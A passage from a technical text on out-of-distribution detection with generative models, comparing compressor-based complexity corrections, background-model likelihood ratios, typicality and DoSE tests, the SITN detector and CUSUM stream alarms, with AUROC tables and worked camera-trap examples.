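Every figure improved except the one for random noise, which stayed at 1. The figures for the simplest images (single colours, handwritten characters, digits and clothing) rose from near 0 to at least 0.99 with all three compressors. So the correction fixes the reversed rankings and still detects the inputs that the plain score detected.

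The best compressor depends on the dataset. Of PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, JPEG2000 is the best for TinyImageNet and the worst for CelebA. The choice makes the biggest difference when Glow is trained on clothing and has to detect digits. The AUROC is then 0.997 with FLIF and 0.841 with PNG, but 0.493 with JPEG2000, which is no better than chance. JPEG2000 is designed mainly for photographs, so it may waste a lot of bits on thin white strokes against black. With PixelCNN++ instead of Glow, the AUROC is 0.967 with FLIF, 0.821 with PNG and 0.687 with JPEG2000.

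PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 also gives the weakest results on photographs. With FLIF, the correction lowered its AUROC for TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589. Serrà and colleagues call this the only case in which the correction did harm, but in their results AUROC also fell slightly for CIFAR-100 with JPEG2000, from 0.526 to 0.514. CIFAR-100 images are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10, so subtracting complexity changes little. The score then depends on how well the model distinguishes the two sets, which PixelCNN++ evidently does poorly.

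Two features of the experiment inflate some of the figures. The first is that the normal images in each comparison are the ones the model was trained on. When Serrà and colleagues scored held-out CIFAR-10 images in place of foreign ones, Glow's corrected AUROC was 0.618 rather than 0.5, so the score partly separates training images from new images of the same kind. This must account for part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100. A monitor should compare incoming inputs with held-out normal data instead of the training data.

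They also report that larger models detect better. Across three increasing sizes of Glow, the AUROC for house numbers rises from 0.765 to 0.783 to 0.950. All three figures are labelled PNG, but 0.950 matches the largest model's FLIF result, and that model's PNG result is listed elsewhere as 0.787. The other foreign sets follow the same pattern, so most of the apparent jump between the two larger models probably comes from a better compressor.

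An operator could also run several compressors and use the shortest result for each input, which would help if different compressors did best on different inputs. In this experiment it made no clear difference, because FLIF almost always produced the shortest file.

### A test from 2026 in which the subtraction often hurts

Nearly all of these results come from models trained on CIFAR-10, where most of the difficult foreign images are simpler than the normal ones. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, tried the correction with two other kinds of normal data as well. Their reference models were continuous normalizing flows, which turn images into noise gradually by following a learned velocity field, and their compressor was PNG. The table gives AUROCs:

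| Trained on | Foreign images | No correction | PNG size subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The first row is close to the earlier result from Serrà and colleagues, who measured 0.787 with PNG and a different type of flow. But the correction made detection worse in four of the six cases. With a model trained on house numbers, the plain code length already detected the foreign images almost perfectly because they are more complex, and subtracting complexity removed that helpful difference.

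The results for faces are more serious, because the corrected score ranks both foreign sets as more normal than the faces. If the averages follow the same order as the rankings, PNG must waste more bits on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers than on faces, by a margin larger than the difference in the model's own divergence. The same thing happens in the second boat example. Overcorrection is a less likely explanation, because subtracting too much complexity would raise the scores of simple images such as house numbers, but their AUROC fell from 0.179 to 0.077.

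Bomatter and colleagues used the correction as a baseline for their own detector, so they had no reason to look for a better compressor, and FLIF might well have done better than PNG. They also point out that a suitable compressor may not exist for less common kinds of data. Their experiment still shows that the correction isn't safe to add by default. It helps when normal inputs are complex and the foreign inputs an operator is worried about are simple, but it can make detection worse when normal inputs are simple.

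Kim and Yoon add noise to the inputs, which changes their entropy, instead of subtracting a complexity estimate from the score. They therefore don't need a compressor that works equally well on all kinds of inputs.

### A background model in place of the compressor

A second generative model can replace the compressor. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) assume that every input has a background part (general statistics that many kinds of data share) and a semantic part (patterns specific to normal data). If the two parts are independent, their code lengths add up. Subtracting the code length under a model that captures only the background should then leave the semantic part's contribution.

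The background model is a second copy of the reference model, trained on damaged normal data. For text-like data, each letter is replaced with probability μ by a random different one. This destroys long patterns but roughly keeps the general statistics. The derivation requires both models to capture the background equally well. This is the even-handedness condition again, and two networks with the same architecture should meet it more easily than a network and PNG.

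With very little damage, the background model is almost the same as the reference model, so the two code lengths almost cancel. With so much damage that every letter becomes random, the background model gives all inputs of the same size the same code length, so subtracting it does not change how they rank. Ren and colleagues found that values of μ between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked well, and that penalising large network weights in the background model often helped further.

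Their main test is on bacterial DNA. A classifier that identifies bacteria from short fragments will be given DNA from many species it was not trained on, since by the estimates they cite, 60% to 80% of sequences belong to unknown bacteria. They used 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 as the normal data, 60 classes discovered between 2011 and 2016 for tuning, and 60 discovered after 2016 for testing. Each input was a fragment of 250 letters (A, C, G or T), and the reference model was a recurrent network that predicts each letter from the ones before it.

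The plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626 and depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C, which varies between bacteria from 16.5% to 75%. GC-content is related to complexity, because a fragment with equal shares of all four letters takes the most bits under a simple code, but it also reflects whether the letter frequencies match those the model has learned. A generic compressor probably would not have corrected for the effect of this match, and it could have found few repeats in a 250-letter fragment. Subtracting the background model's code length raised the AUROC to 0.732, or 0.755 with the weight penalty, and made the score roughly independent of GC-content. The best alternative that used only classifiers' outputs, an adaptation of ODIN, reached 0.697.

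An AUROC of 0.755 still means that the detector ranks about one pair in four in the wrong order. It did better on bacteria that are genetically more distant from the normal classes, with a correlation of 0.570 between distance and AUROC. This helps if the aim is to notice truly new organisms, but the close relatives it detects less well are probably also the ones a classifier most easily confuses with the known classes.

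On images, the same method raised the AUROC for digits against clothing from 0.089 to 0.994, and for house numbers against CIFAR-10 from 0.095 to 0.930. The 0.930 figure has a standard error of 0.042 over ten training runs, so a single background model may do noticeably better or worse. Ren and colleagues chose their settings using foreign data that was not in the final test, such as greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 images for the CIFAR-10 model. An operator without foreign examples has to simulate some, which they report is also possible.

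### Subtracting local detail

If the likelihood mostly reflects how well a model predicts pixels from their neighbours, as the experiments on Glow suggest, the background model could be one that captures only local structure. Mingtian Zhang, Andi Zhang and Steven McDonagh proposed this in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021). Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, describe the method as a ratio between two autoregressive models, one trained on global features and the other on local ones. In bits, the score is the code length under the global model minus the code length under the local model. Both models compress a picture of plain sky well, so the effect of its simplicity largely cancels. The remaining difference reflects how much the picture's larger structure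 helps the global model, which should depend more on whether that structure resembles the training data than on how simple the picture is. In Goodier and Campbell's comparison of published results, this method has AUROCs of 1.000 for digits against clothing and 0.969 for house numbers against CIFAR-10, slightly above the best results with FLIF on both pairs.

Goodier and Campbell apply a similar idea to diffusion models without training a second model. Diffusion models show the complexity bias too. A diffusion model's score is an average of its denoising errors at many noise levels. At low noise levels, only fine detail is missing, and the network can predict the noise easily on a simple image whatever the image shows. At high noise levels, it has to rely on what it has learned about larger structure. Their score is

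(average error over all noise levels) − (average error over the lowest noise levels)

where the second average covers the lowest half, third, fifth, tenth or twentieth of the levels. It thus serves as a background model. Both averages give higher noise levels more weight.

For digits against clothing, the AUROC was 0.784 without the subtraction, 0.985 when the program subtracted the average over the lowest half, and 1.000 for each smaller share. For house numbers against CIFAR-10, it was already 0.941 without the subtraction and at most 0.964 with it. The 0.941 is hard to reconcile with the same paper's plot of average errors for the CIFAR-10 model, in which normal images have larger errors than house numbers at every noise level. Those errors should produce a reversed ranking, so the second pair is weak evidence for the method. Goodier and Campbell tested only these two pairs, with 1,000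 images from each dataset.

The method doesn't require training a background model, but each score takes a lot of computation. The published procedure runs the network on 100 noisy copies of the image to get the first average. To get the second, it repeats this as many times as the share requires. For the lowest tenth, it repeats this ten times, which brings the total to 1,100 network evaluations for one image.

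### The ideal compressor and the false-alarm bound

All these scores compare the reference model with some other code. The theory of algorithmic randomness describes what happens when that other code is the best one possible. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an input x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. No algorithm can compute it in general, but every lossless compressor gives an upper bound, apart from the constant length of the program that decompresses the file. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* uses it to define the randomness deficiency of x under a distribution P:

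δ(x) = −log2 P(x) − K(x | P*)

Here P* is the shortest description of P, and the bar means that the program may use P*. δ is the corrected score computed with an ideal compressor that, unlike PNG, can also use a description of normal data. Up to an additive constant, δ flags everything that any computable test of the same general kind flags.

One property carries over to real compressors. The code lengths of any decodable code satisfy Kraft's inequality, which means that 2^−L(x), summed over all possible inputs, is at most 1. Suppose that normal inputs follow P exactly and the score is −log2 P(x) − L(x) in total bits. Then the average of 2^score over normal inputs is

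Σ P(x) · 2^−L(x) / P(x) = Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 1, the probability that it reaches 2^t is at most 2^−t. A total score of 20 bits or more therefore occurs in at most about one in a million normal inputs. This limit holds for any compressor, although a bad one can cause the detector to miss shifted inputs.

The guarantee requires the exact distribution P, which no operator has. In the camera example, the model's errors add an average of 920 bits per normal picture, far more than the 20 bits the bound covers. The pictures' scores stay below zero only because the compressor wastes even more bits. Operators still have to set the threshold using held-out data.

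### Why very short and very long codes are both suspicious

Deficiency rises when another code is much shorter than expected, while a plain code-length alarm goes off when the code is too long. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* shows with strings of random bits that these two ideas agree. Suppose a camera trap's log contains a 1 for each picture with an animal and a 0 for each empty one, and 10% of pictures normally contain an animal. The default code uses 3.32 bits for a 1 and 0.15 for a 0. An alternative code for a log of 1,000 pictures first states how many contain an animal, which takes about 10 bits, and then states which ones they are:

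| Pictures with an animal | Default code, bits | Alternative code, bits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 10 | 142 |
| 20 | 215 | 148 | 67 |
| 100 | 469 | 474 | −5 |
| 200 | 786 | 727 | 59 |

The default code length falls when animals become rarer and rises when they become more common, so an alarm for long codes would go off only for the last row. The difference rises in both cases. In the first row, the camera suddenly produces only empty pictures. Scoring each picture separately would miss this shift, even with a perfect model, but the alternative code reveals it because it encodes the whole log at once.

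The same theory can help locate where a fault began. If several measurements influence one another through independent mechanisms, the deficiency of the whole set equals the sum of the mechanisms' deficiencies, up to a constant. A weak anomaly in one mechanism therefore can't cause a stronger one further along. The Lempel-Ziv experiment is a small test of this on chains of four values, each with ten digits of precision and one of them altered. A random ten-digit increment takes about 33 bits to describe. The altered value needs almost no bits, so it has a deficiency of almost 33 bits even though it looks ordinary by itself. The experiment assumed that exactly one value had changed, so it didn't test whether the compressor would flag an unaltered chain.

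### Atypicality and maximum-entropy coding

In *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, Sabeti and Høst-Madsen (2017) define a sequence as atypical if a different code, working from the sequence alone, describes it in fewer bits than the best code for typical data. They chose this definition because many improbable inputs are just junk, whereas a shorter alternative description means that the data have a structure of their own. The corrected score applies nearly the same rule to single images when its threshold is zero.

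The rule is fair only if the alternative code's length includes everything needed to decode the data. Suppose that normal data are random noise with mean zero and that the alternative code allows a different mean. The code must then include that mean, which takes about ½ log2 l bits for a sequence of l values. If the unusual stretch lies inside a longer recording, the code must also include its start and length, which takes a fixed number of bits τ plus about log2 l. The alternative code is shorter overall only if it saves more bits on the data than these additions use.

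They also work out how often normal noise will appear atypical by chance. In this example, the probability falls in proportion to l^−3/2, and every additional bit in τ halves its upper bound, so τ acts as the alarm threshold. An alternative code with more adjustable parameters needs more bits to describe them and causes fewer false alarms, but the shift must be larger before the code saves enough bits to trigger an alarm. Serrà and colleagues object that implementations of atypicality depend on strong assumptions about the form of the data, which makes them hard to combine with neural generative models.

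Abolfazli and colleagues combine the two in maximum-entropy coding, which tests a batch of inputs instead of a single one. Their method starts with a list of statistics, such as the average or the correlations between values. For each statistic, it computes the value in the batch and finds the highest-entropy distribution with that value, which is the one that assumes the least beyond it. Each distribution gives an alternative code. The method adds the bits needed to state the statistic, combines the alternative codes into one, and raises an alarm if the result is shorter than the default code by more than a threshold.

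For example, suppose that normal inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a batch contains 50 numbers that all lie between 0.4 and 0.5. Every number has the same density under the default distribution, so the batch has the same likelihood as a normal one. A code based on a histogram with ten bins saves 3.3 bits per number, or 166 bits in total, and needs about 25 bits to state the histogram. The net saving of about 141 bits shows that the batch is clearly foreign.

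Abolfazli and colleagues prove that the smallest shift a statistic can detect grows with its number of parameters, so they include simple statistics alongside complicated ones. For images, they apply the codes to Glow's output values instead of the pixels. This gives the alternative codes some knowledge of normal data, which the definition of deficiency requires.

They tested the method on batches of handwritten digits, with slightly altered digits as the foreign inputs, and compared it with a test of whether a batch's average likelihood is close to its normal value. With 50 images per batch, maximum-entropy coding had an AUROC of 1.000 for digits resized by factors between 0.8 and 1.2, while the likelihood test had 0.502. For darkened digits, the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.430. The likelihood test did better in one case, digits resized by factors between 1 and 1.1, with 0.944 against 0.788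 at 50 images per batch and 0.980 against 0.911 at 200.

The method has only had an easy test so far. Its calculations become unreliable for large images, so the test used digits shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, or 64 values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The method also needs a batch of images that all come from the same source. The alternative codes would save much less on a stream with a few foreign inputs among many normal ones.

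## Two-sided tests and combinations of statistics

Subtracting a second code length requires a compressor or background model that suits the data. Other detectors need neither and instead flag any code length that is unusually long or short for normal data. They check for short codes because simple foreign inputs usually take far fewer bits than normal inputs. Some also check other statistics of the model in the same way. These detectors catch many of the simple images that a one-sided alarm misses, but most still flag normal inputs that are unusually plain or busy.

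### Comparing a batch with the average code length

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* turns the idea of a typical set into a test on a batch of M inputs. The test measures how far the batch's mean code length is from the entropy H of the model:

ε = | (1/M) Σ −log2 p(x_m) − H |

Nobody can compute the entropy of a large neural model exactly. An operator could estimate it from images that the model generates, but in the paper's experiments the average code length of the training data worked markedly better. The threshold comes from a bootstrap, which imitates many normal batches by resampling:

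1. Before training, the operator sets aside some normal inputs, and later computes their code lengths under the finished model.
2. A program draws M of these at random, with replacement, and computes ε for them.
3. It repeats this many times and takes the 99th percentile of the results as the threshold.

Each batch size needs its own threshold, but the program can compute them all before deployment. The table shows the share of batches that the test rejected, using Glow models:

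| Glow trained on | Images in the batch | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Clothing (held out) | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Clothing | Digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (held out) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

With ten images per batch, the test detects the two best-known reversed cases every time. With two, it misses most of them.

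Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why small batches are a problem. Take a band that extends ε to either side of the true entropy of normal data. They prove that the probability of a normal batch of s inputs falling outside this band is at most

(KL² + Var/s) / ε²

where KL is the model's divergence from normal data and Var is the variance of the code length among normal inputs. Training reduces only the divergence. Averaging over a batch shrinks the variance term, but for a single input it counts in full, so the band has to be wide to let normal inputs through.

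Suppose that code lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per dimension in every stream, and that normal pictures from the forest camera average 3.3. To pass 99% of normal pictures one at a time, the band must run from about 2.0 to 4.6. The boats average 2.5, so the test flags only about one boat picture in six. For the averages of batches of 25, the band narrows to between 3.04 and 3.56. Practically every batch of boats then falls outside it, but so does practically every batch of deer behind leaves, which average 4.15. Larger batches make the test more sensitive both to foreign content and to harmless changes in complexity.

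Morningstar and colleagues also object that the test treats a batch as entirely normal or entirely foreign. If one picture in ten shows a boat, the mean falls by only 0.08 bits per dimension, and the operator needs batches of about 260 pictures to detect the change even half the time.

Larger batches don't help the typicality test if the foreign inputs have the same mean code length as normal ones. A PixelCNN trained on clothing images gave notMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts, almost the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing. With 25 images per batch, the test rejected 1% of the letter batches and 5% of the clothing batches. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the mean code length of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the reference value than that of held-out faces, so a threshold that rejected the photographs would also reject the faces.

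The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions of code lengths instead of their means. Under the ImageNet model, it rejected 89% of the 25-image CIFAR-10 batches, compared with 74% for the typicality test. It rejected no batches of two images, and it can't detect a shift when the two code-length distributions coincide, as they did for the letters. A slower test, which uses the model's gradients to compare a batch with stored training images, rejected every batch of ten letters.

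### What a two-sided alarm does to normal inputs

The score depends on complexity just as much when the alarm is two-sided. In the earlier illustration, code length and PNG size had a correlation of 0.8 among normal inputs, and the overall false-positive rate was 5%. A one-sided alarm flagged about 35% of the busiest tenth of inputs. A two-sided alarm would flag about 20% of the busiest tenth and 20% of the plainest tenth, and these two groups would account for around 80% of all false alarms.

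Bomatter and colleagues used their flow trained on CIFAR-10 to rank the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 26,032 images of house numbers from most to least foreign. House numbers made up 72% of the images, so a random choice of 150 would contain about 108 of them, but the 150 images with the longest code lengths contained none. The false alarms at the top of that ranking were complex CIFAR-10 images. Ranking by distance from the average code length, which is the typicality test for a single image, instead put mostly simple CIFAR-10 photographs at the top, many with plain backgrounds.

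CIFAR-10 contains both the longest and the shortest code lengths in this comparison because its photographs vary so much in complexity. The house numbers are simple, but the plainest CIFAR-10 images are even simpler. The typicality score still had an AUROC of 0.790 for house numbers, compared with 0.105 for the plain code length, because most CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to the average code length than most house numbers are. A score can therefore have a good AUROC but perform poorly among its highest values, which an operator would investigate first.

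For faces, the typicality score had an AUROC of 0.421, below both chance and the 0.496 of the plain code length. The code lengths of the faces overlap heavily with those of CIFAR-10 and are less spread out, so a random face tends to have a code length closer to the CIFAR-10 average than a random CIFAR-10 photograph does.

### Adding other statistics of the model

A model may process two kinds of input differently even if they have the same code length. Morningstar and colleagues propose density of states estimation (DoSE), which measures how common an input's values are on several statistics at once. For example, the peak of a high-dimensional Gaussian is an atypical point with an ordinary first coordinate, so a detector that checked only that coordinate would miss it. The name comes from physics, where the density of states is the number of configurations of a system that share the same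 value of some property.

To build the detector, the operator computes the statistics for every training input and estimates how often each value occurs. One version fits a smooth curve to each statistic separately and adds up the log-densities, which treats the statistics as independent. Another uses a one-class support vector machine to fit a single boundary around all the statistics together. The operator then sets the threshold using held-out normal data. Morningstar and colleagues use several statistics because many gave indistinguishable values for the bound, so they couldn't tell from their theory which was best.

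For a flow, DoSE's statistics are the log-likelihood and the two terms that add up to it, the log-density of the flow's output and the stretching term. Suppose these two terms normally contribute 2.05 and 1.25 bits per dimension to the code length, but contribute 2.3 and 1.0 for a foreign picture. The total is 3.3 in both cases, so the typicality test does not flag the picture, but DoSE may still flag it because it also uses each term separately.

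In Bomatter and colleagues' experiments, the extra statistics raised the AUROC on house numbers only slightly, from 0.790 for typicality to 0.802 for DoSE. They helped more on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images altered by 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The average AUROC there was 0.59 for the plain code length, 0.69 for typicality and 0.78 for DoSE. But normal images still dominated the 150 highest DoSE scores. DoSE includes the log-likelihood among its statistics, so an extreme code length raises the score whatever the image shows.

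Kamkari and colleagues combine the likelihood with local intrinsic dimension (how many independent ways an input can vary). An input passes as normal only if both exceed their thresholds. The dimension threshold is meant to catch simple foreign inputs that have a high likelihood.

The rule uses geometry more than a two-sided test does, since a short code length does not trigger an alarm by itself. However, it keeps the one-sided likelihood alarm, so a complex normal input can still fail the first condition. A simple normal input can fail the second, because intrinsic dimension tends to be low for simple images too. Bomatter and colleagues also object that estimating this dimension for a flow requires the full Jacobian matrix, which is feasible for an architecture like Glow but requires too much computation for modern flows.

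Combining several models instead of several statistics has worked less well. The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), which Choi, Jang and Alemi proposed for this task, takes the mean log-likelihood across an ensemble and subtracts the variance, on the theory that likelihoods vary more between models when an input comes from outside the training distribution. When Bomatter and colleagues trained five flows on CIFAR-10, the variances for house-number images and CIFAR-10 images overlapped heavily, and the AUROC was only 0.332. The team that proposed the typicality test could not reproduce the original WAIC results either.

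### Likelihood and its gradient

The gradient of the log-likelihood shows how much the score would change if the pixels changed slightly. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, combine its size with the log-likelihood itself. They call the gradient's size "typicality", but it is a different statistic from the one in the batch test. Their combined score is

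| (log p(x) − μ_L) / σ_L | + | (g(x) − μ_T) / σ_T |

where g(x) is the length of the gradient, and each μ and σ is the mean and standard deviation of that statistic on the training data. An input that is two standard deviations from the mean on one statistic and one on the other scores 3, regardless of the directions.

They apply the score to Glow and to their own model, CovariateFlow, which is designed to detect faults such as sensor noise or a badly focused lens. A blur filter splits each image into a smooth version and the fine detail that the filter removes. The flow learns the probability of the detail given the smooth version, so it doesn't have to model what the image shows. CovariateFlow has fewer than a million parameters.

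Viviers and colleagues trained the models on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones at five levels of severity. CIFAR-10 had 19 corruptions, and ImageNet200, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, had 15. The table shows average AUROCs:

| Data and model | Log-likelihood | Gradient size | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Glow | 0.577 | 0.416 | 0.693 |
| CIFAR-10, CovariateFlow | 0.583 | 0.455 | 0.749 |
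| ImageNet200, Glow | 0.362 | 0.510 | 0.645 |
| ImageNet200, CovariateFlow | 0.255 | 0.618 | 0.723 |

The log-likelihood was very sensitive to noise, which adds detail, but was high for blurred and recoloured images. The gradient had the opposite strengths. The log-likelihood did worse on ImageNet200 partly because a smaller share of the corruptions there add noise. At the highest severity on ImageNet200, the combined score with CovariateFlow reached 0.800.

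These results don't show that the combined score is independent of complexity, and in this application it doesn't need to be. The corrupted images show the same objects as the originals, but many of the corruptions add or remove detail, so the benchmark counts many alarms triggered by complexity as correct detections. That suits someone who wants to detect an out-of-focus camera, but not someone looking only for new content, because a naturally busy or hazy scene can also be far from the average on both statistics. Even for detecting faults, the score is far from reliable, with a false-positive rate of 60.1% at a true-positive rate of 95% on ImageNet200.

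### The path from the input to noise

Diffusion models provide more statistics, because computing the likelihood of an input means following it along a path until it becomes noise. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) test whether the shape of this path reveals foreign inputs. They expect normal inputs to follow short, smooth paths through regions the model has learned well, and foreign inputs to follow longer, more erratic ones.

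Their inputs are three-dimensional structures of proteins with a small molecule, the ligand, bound in a pocket. They removed seven whole protein families from the data and trained on 10,510 of the remaining structures. Most of the held-out families had lower likelihoods than the training data, although the distributions overlapped a lot. The exception was the carbonic anhydrases, which had higher likelihoods than the training data. Graber and colleagues attribute this to the lower complexity of these structures, which are much simpler and have fewer ligand atoms.

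They then added 18 path statistics to the likelihood. Among other things, these measure how far the path deviates from a direct route, how abruptly it accelerates, and how strongly its direction depends on small changes in position. A classifier fits one probability density to these features for normal structures and another for foreign ones, and uses the log of their ratio as the score. For comparison, the last column shows the best of five standard anomaly detectors applied to the internal features of GEMS, a network that predicts how strongly a ligand binds. The numbers are AUROCs:

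| Held-out family | Likelihood and path statistics | Features of GEMS |
|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 0.963 | 0.922 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.951 | 0.728 |
| HSP82 chaperones | 0.939 | 0.659 |
| Urokinase-type plasminogen activators | 0.888 | 0.928 |
| Serine/threonine-protein kinases | 0.842 | 0.804 |
| Oestrogen receptors | 0.754 | 0.721 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.639 | 0.919 |

Graber and colleagues conclude that the path statistics overcome the complexity bias, and describe the method as unsupervised. But they fit the classifier's second density to samples of the same foreign family it later has to detect. With such samples, even a classifier that used only the likelihood could learn that unusually high values indicate carbonic anhydrases. So we can't tell from the 0.951 whether the path statistics are independent of complexity or the classifier learned to recognise simple structures.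 An operator who doesn't know what the next shift will look like could not fit the second density. Graber and colleagues also drew the normal examples for their evaluation from the training data, which may raise the figures somewhat.

Path statistics can also respond to image quality instead of content. Heng, Thiery and Soh had earlier used the rate of change and curvature of diffusion paths to detect foreign images. Bomatter and colleagues cite their result for distinguishing faces from CIFAR-10 images, where the AUROC was 0.999 when the lower-resolution images were enlarged but 0.502 when the higher-resolution ones were shrunk. Enlarging an image blurs it, and the detector had evidently relied on the blur.

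### Testing whether the output looks like noise

A flow trained on normal images turns them into Gaussian noise, so a monitor can ignore the likelihood and check whether the flow's output has the properties of that noise. The batch experiments in the typicality paper included an early version of this test, which checked only how far the output was from the centre of the Gaussian. With Glow trained on clothing, the test rejected none of the batches of digits, even with 25 images per batch.

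Distance from the centre is a weak check on its own. A list of 3,072 values that are all either 1 or −1 has exactly the expected distance but looks nothing like random draws from a bell curve. Bomatter and colleagues' own detector, Signal in the Noise (SITN), examines the individual values. If the input is normal and the flow is accurate, these values should look like independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image provides 3,072 of them, enough for a statistical test on one image.

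The first statistic, from the Anderson–Darling test, checks whether the values follow a bell curve. With the D values sorted from z_1 to z_D, and Φ(z) as the probability that a standard normal draw is below z, it is

A = −D − Σ [(2i − 1)/D] · [ln Φ(z_i) + ln(1 − Φ(z_(D+1−i)))]

A is large if the values have the wrong mean, spread or shape. But it ignores their order, so it would miss normally distributed values arranged in stripes. The second statistic covers this case by splitting the output into waves of different frequencies and dividing the standard deviation of their power by their mean power. The result is about 1 for pure noise and rises when a pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies.

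SITN converts each statistic into the share of held-out normal images with a lower value, then uses the larger of the two shares as the score. If the statistics were independent, a threshold of 0.99 would flag about 2% of normal images instead of 1%, because each image has two chances to exceed it. Bomatter and colleagues therefore use half of the held-out images to compute the shares and the other half to set the threshold. On CIFAR-10, the resulting false-positive rates were close to the intended ones.

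They describe this as strict control of the false-positive rate, but the guarantee they prove is loose. With 5,000 held-out images, 95% confidence and an intended rate of 1%, it ensures only that the true rate is below about 16%. Lowering that limit to 2% would take roughly a million images.

The table compares AUROCs for single images from the same continuous flows:

| Trained on | Foreign images | Code length | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
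|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | Faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN is the best or nearly the best in every row, and, unlike the PNG correction, it works when the normal images are faces. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE. It was much better at detecting JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.65), but worse than the plain code length at detecting added Gaussian noise (0.91 against 1.00).

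Bomatter and colleagues measured the dependence on complexity directly by plotting each detector's score against PNG size for the CIFAR-10 test images alone. These images are all normal, so any relationship between score and size affects false alarms. They fitted curves instead of straight lines, which matters because two-sided scores can be high for both very small and very large files. Code length, typicality and DoSE all depended strongly on PNG size, while SITN did not. SITN therefore has the best evidence in this family of reducing the dependence on complexity, though that evidence comes from one dataset and from the team that developed SITN.

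SITN still has trouble with some simple images. The flow doesn't fully turn large areas of constant colour into noise, so patches of the background remain visible in its output and raise the Anderson–Darling statistic. This happens with ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs as well as with foreign images. Bomatter and colleagues suspect the network's architecture is the cause, so a different flow might avoid the problem. An operator whose normal inputs include many plain backgrounds, such as open sky or fresh snow, should check how often SITN flags those images.

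## Turning scores into change-point alarms

A stream monitor checks after each new input whether the scores so far show a lasting change. It can detect changes too small to see in any single score, because small differences in the same direction add up over many inputs while random variation largely cancels out.

Suppose the code lengths of normal pictures from the forest camera follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.3 bits per dimension and a standard deviation of 0.4, and a change raises the mean to 3.7. The AUROC for single pictures is then only 0.76. If the operator flags pictures one at a time and accepts one false alarm per 10,000 pictures, the threshold has to be 4.79. After the change, this monitor takes about 300 pictures on average to flag one, while a monitor that accumulates evidence across pictures takes about 18.

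### The CUSUM recursion

E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. It uses two distributions of scores, f0 for normal inputs and f1 for inputs after the kind of change the operator wants to detect. For each score x_t, the program computes

ℓ_t = ln [f1(x_t) / f0(x_t)]

which is positive if the score is more probable after the change than before it. The program then updates a running total that starts at zero,

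W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + ℓ_t)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. Both distributions describe a single number, so the operator can estimate f0 from held-out normal scores even if the inputs themselves have thousands of values.

If f0 and f1 are bell curves with means μ0 and μ1 and the same standard deviation σ, the increment is a straight line:

ℓ_t = [(μ1 − μ0) / σ²] · [x_t − (μ0 + μ1)/2] = 2.5 (x_t − 3.5)

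Five pictures in a row might give these values:

| Code length | Increment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3.9 | +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.6 | +0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3.4 | −0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4.1 | +1.50 | 2.50 |

The increment averages −0.5 on normal pictures and +0.5 after the change. Without the reset to zero, the total would fall far below zero during a long normal period and would have to climb back after a change, delaying the alarm.

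CUSUM guarantees an average run length of at least e^h. With h = ln 10,000 = 9.21, that is 10,000 pictures, or 100 days at 100 pictures a day. The detection delay is about 9.21/0.5, or 18 pictures. Making the guaranteed run length ten times longer adds only about five pictures to the delay. The guarantee is conservative here, since a standard approximation for bell-curve scores gives an average run length of about 64,000 pictures.

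The guarantee requires the normal scores to be independent and to follow f0. It doesn't depend on f1, so a bad guess about the size of the change makes the monitor slower to detect the change but doesn't cause more false alarms.

### Boats and wet leaves on the stream

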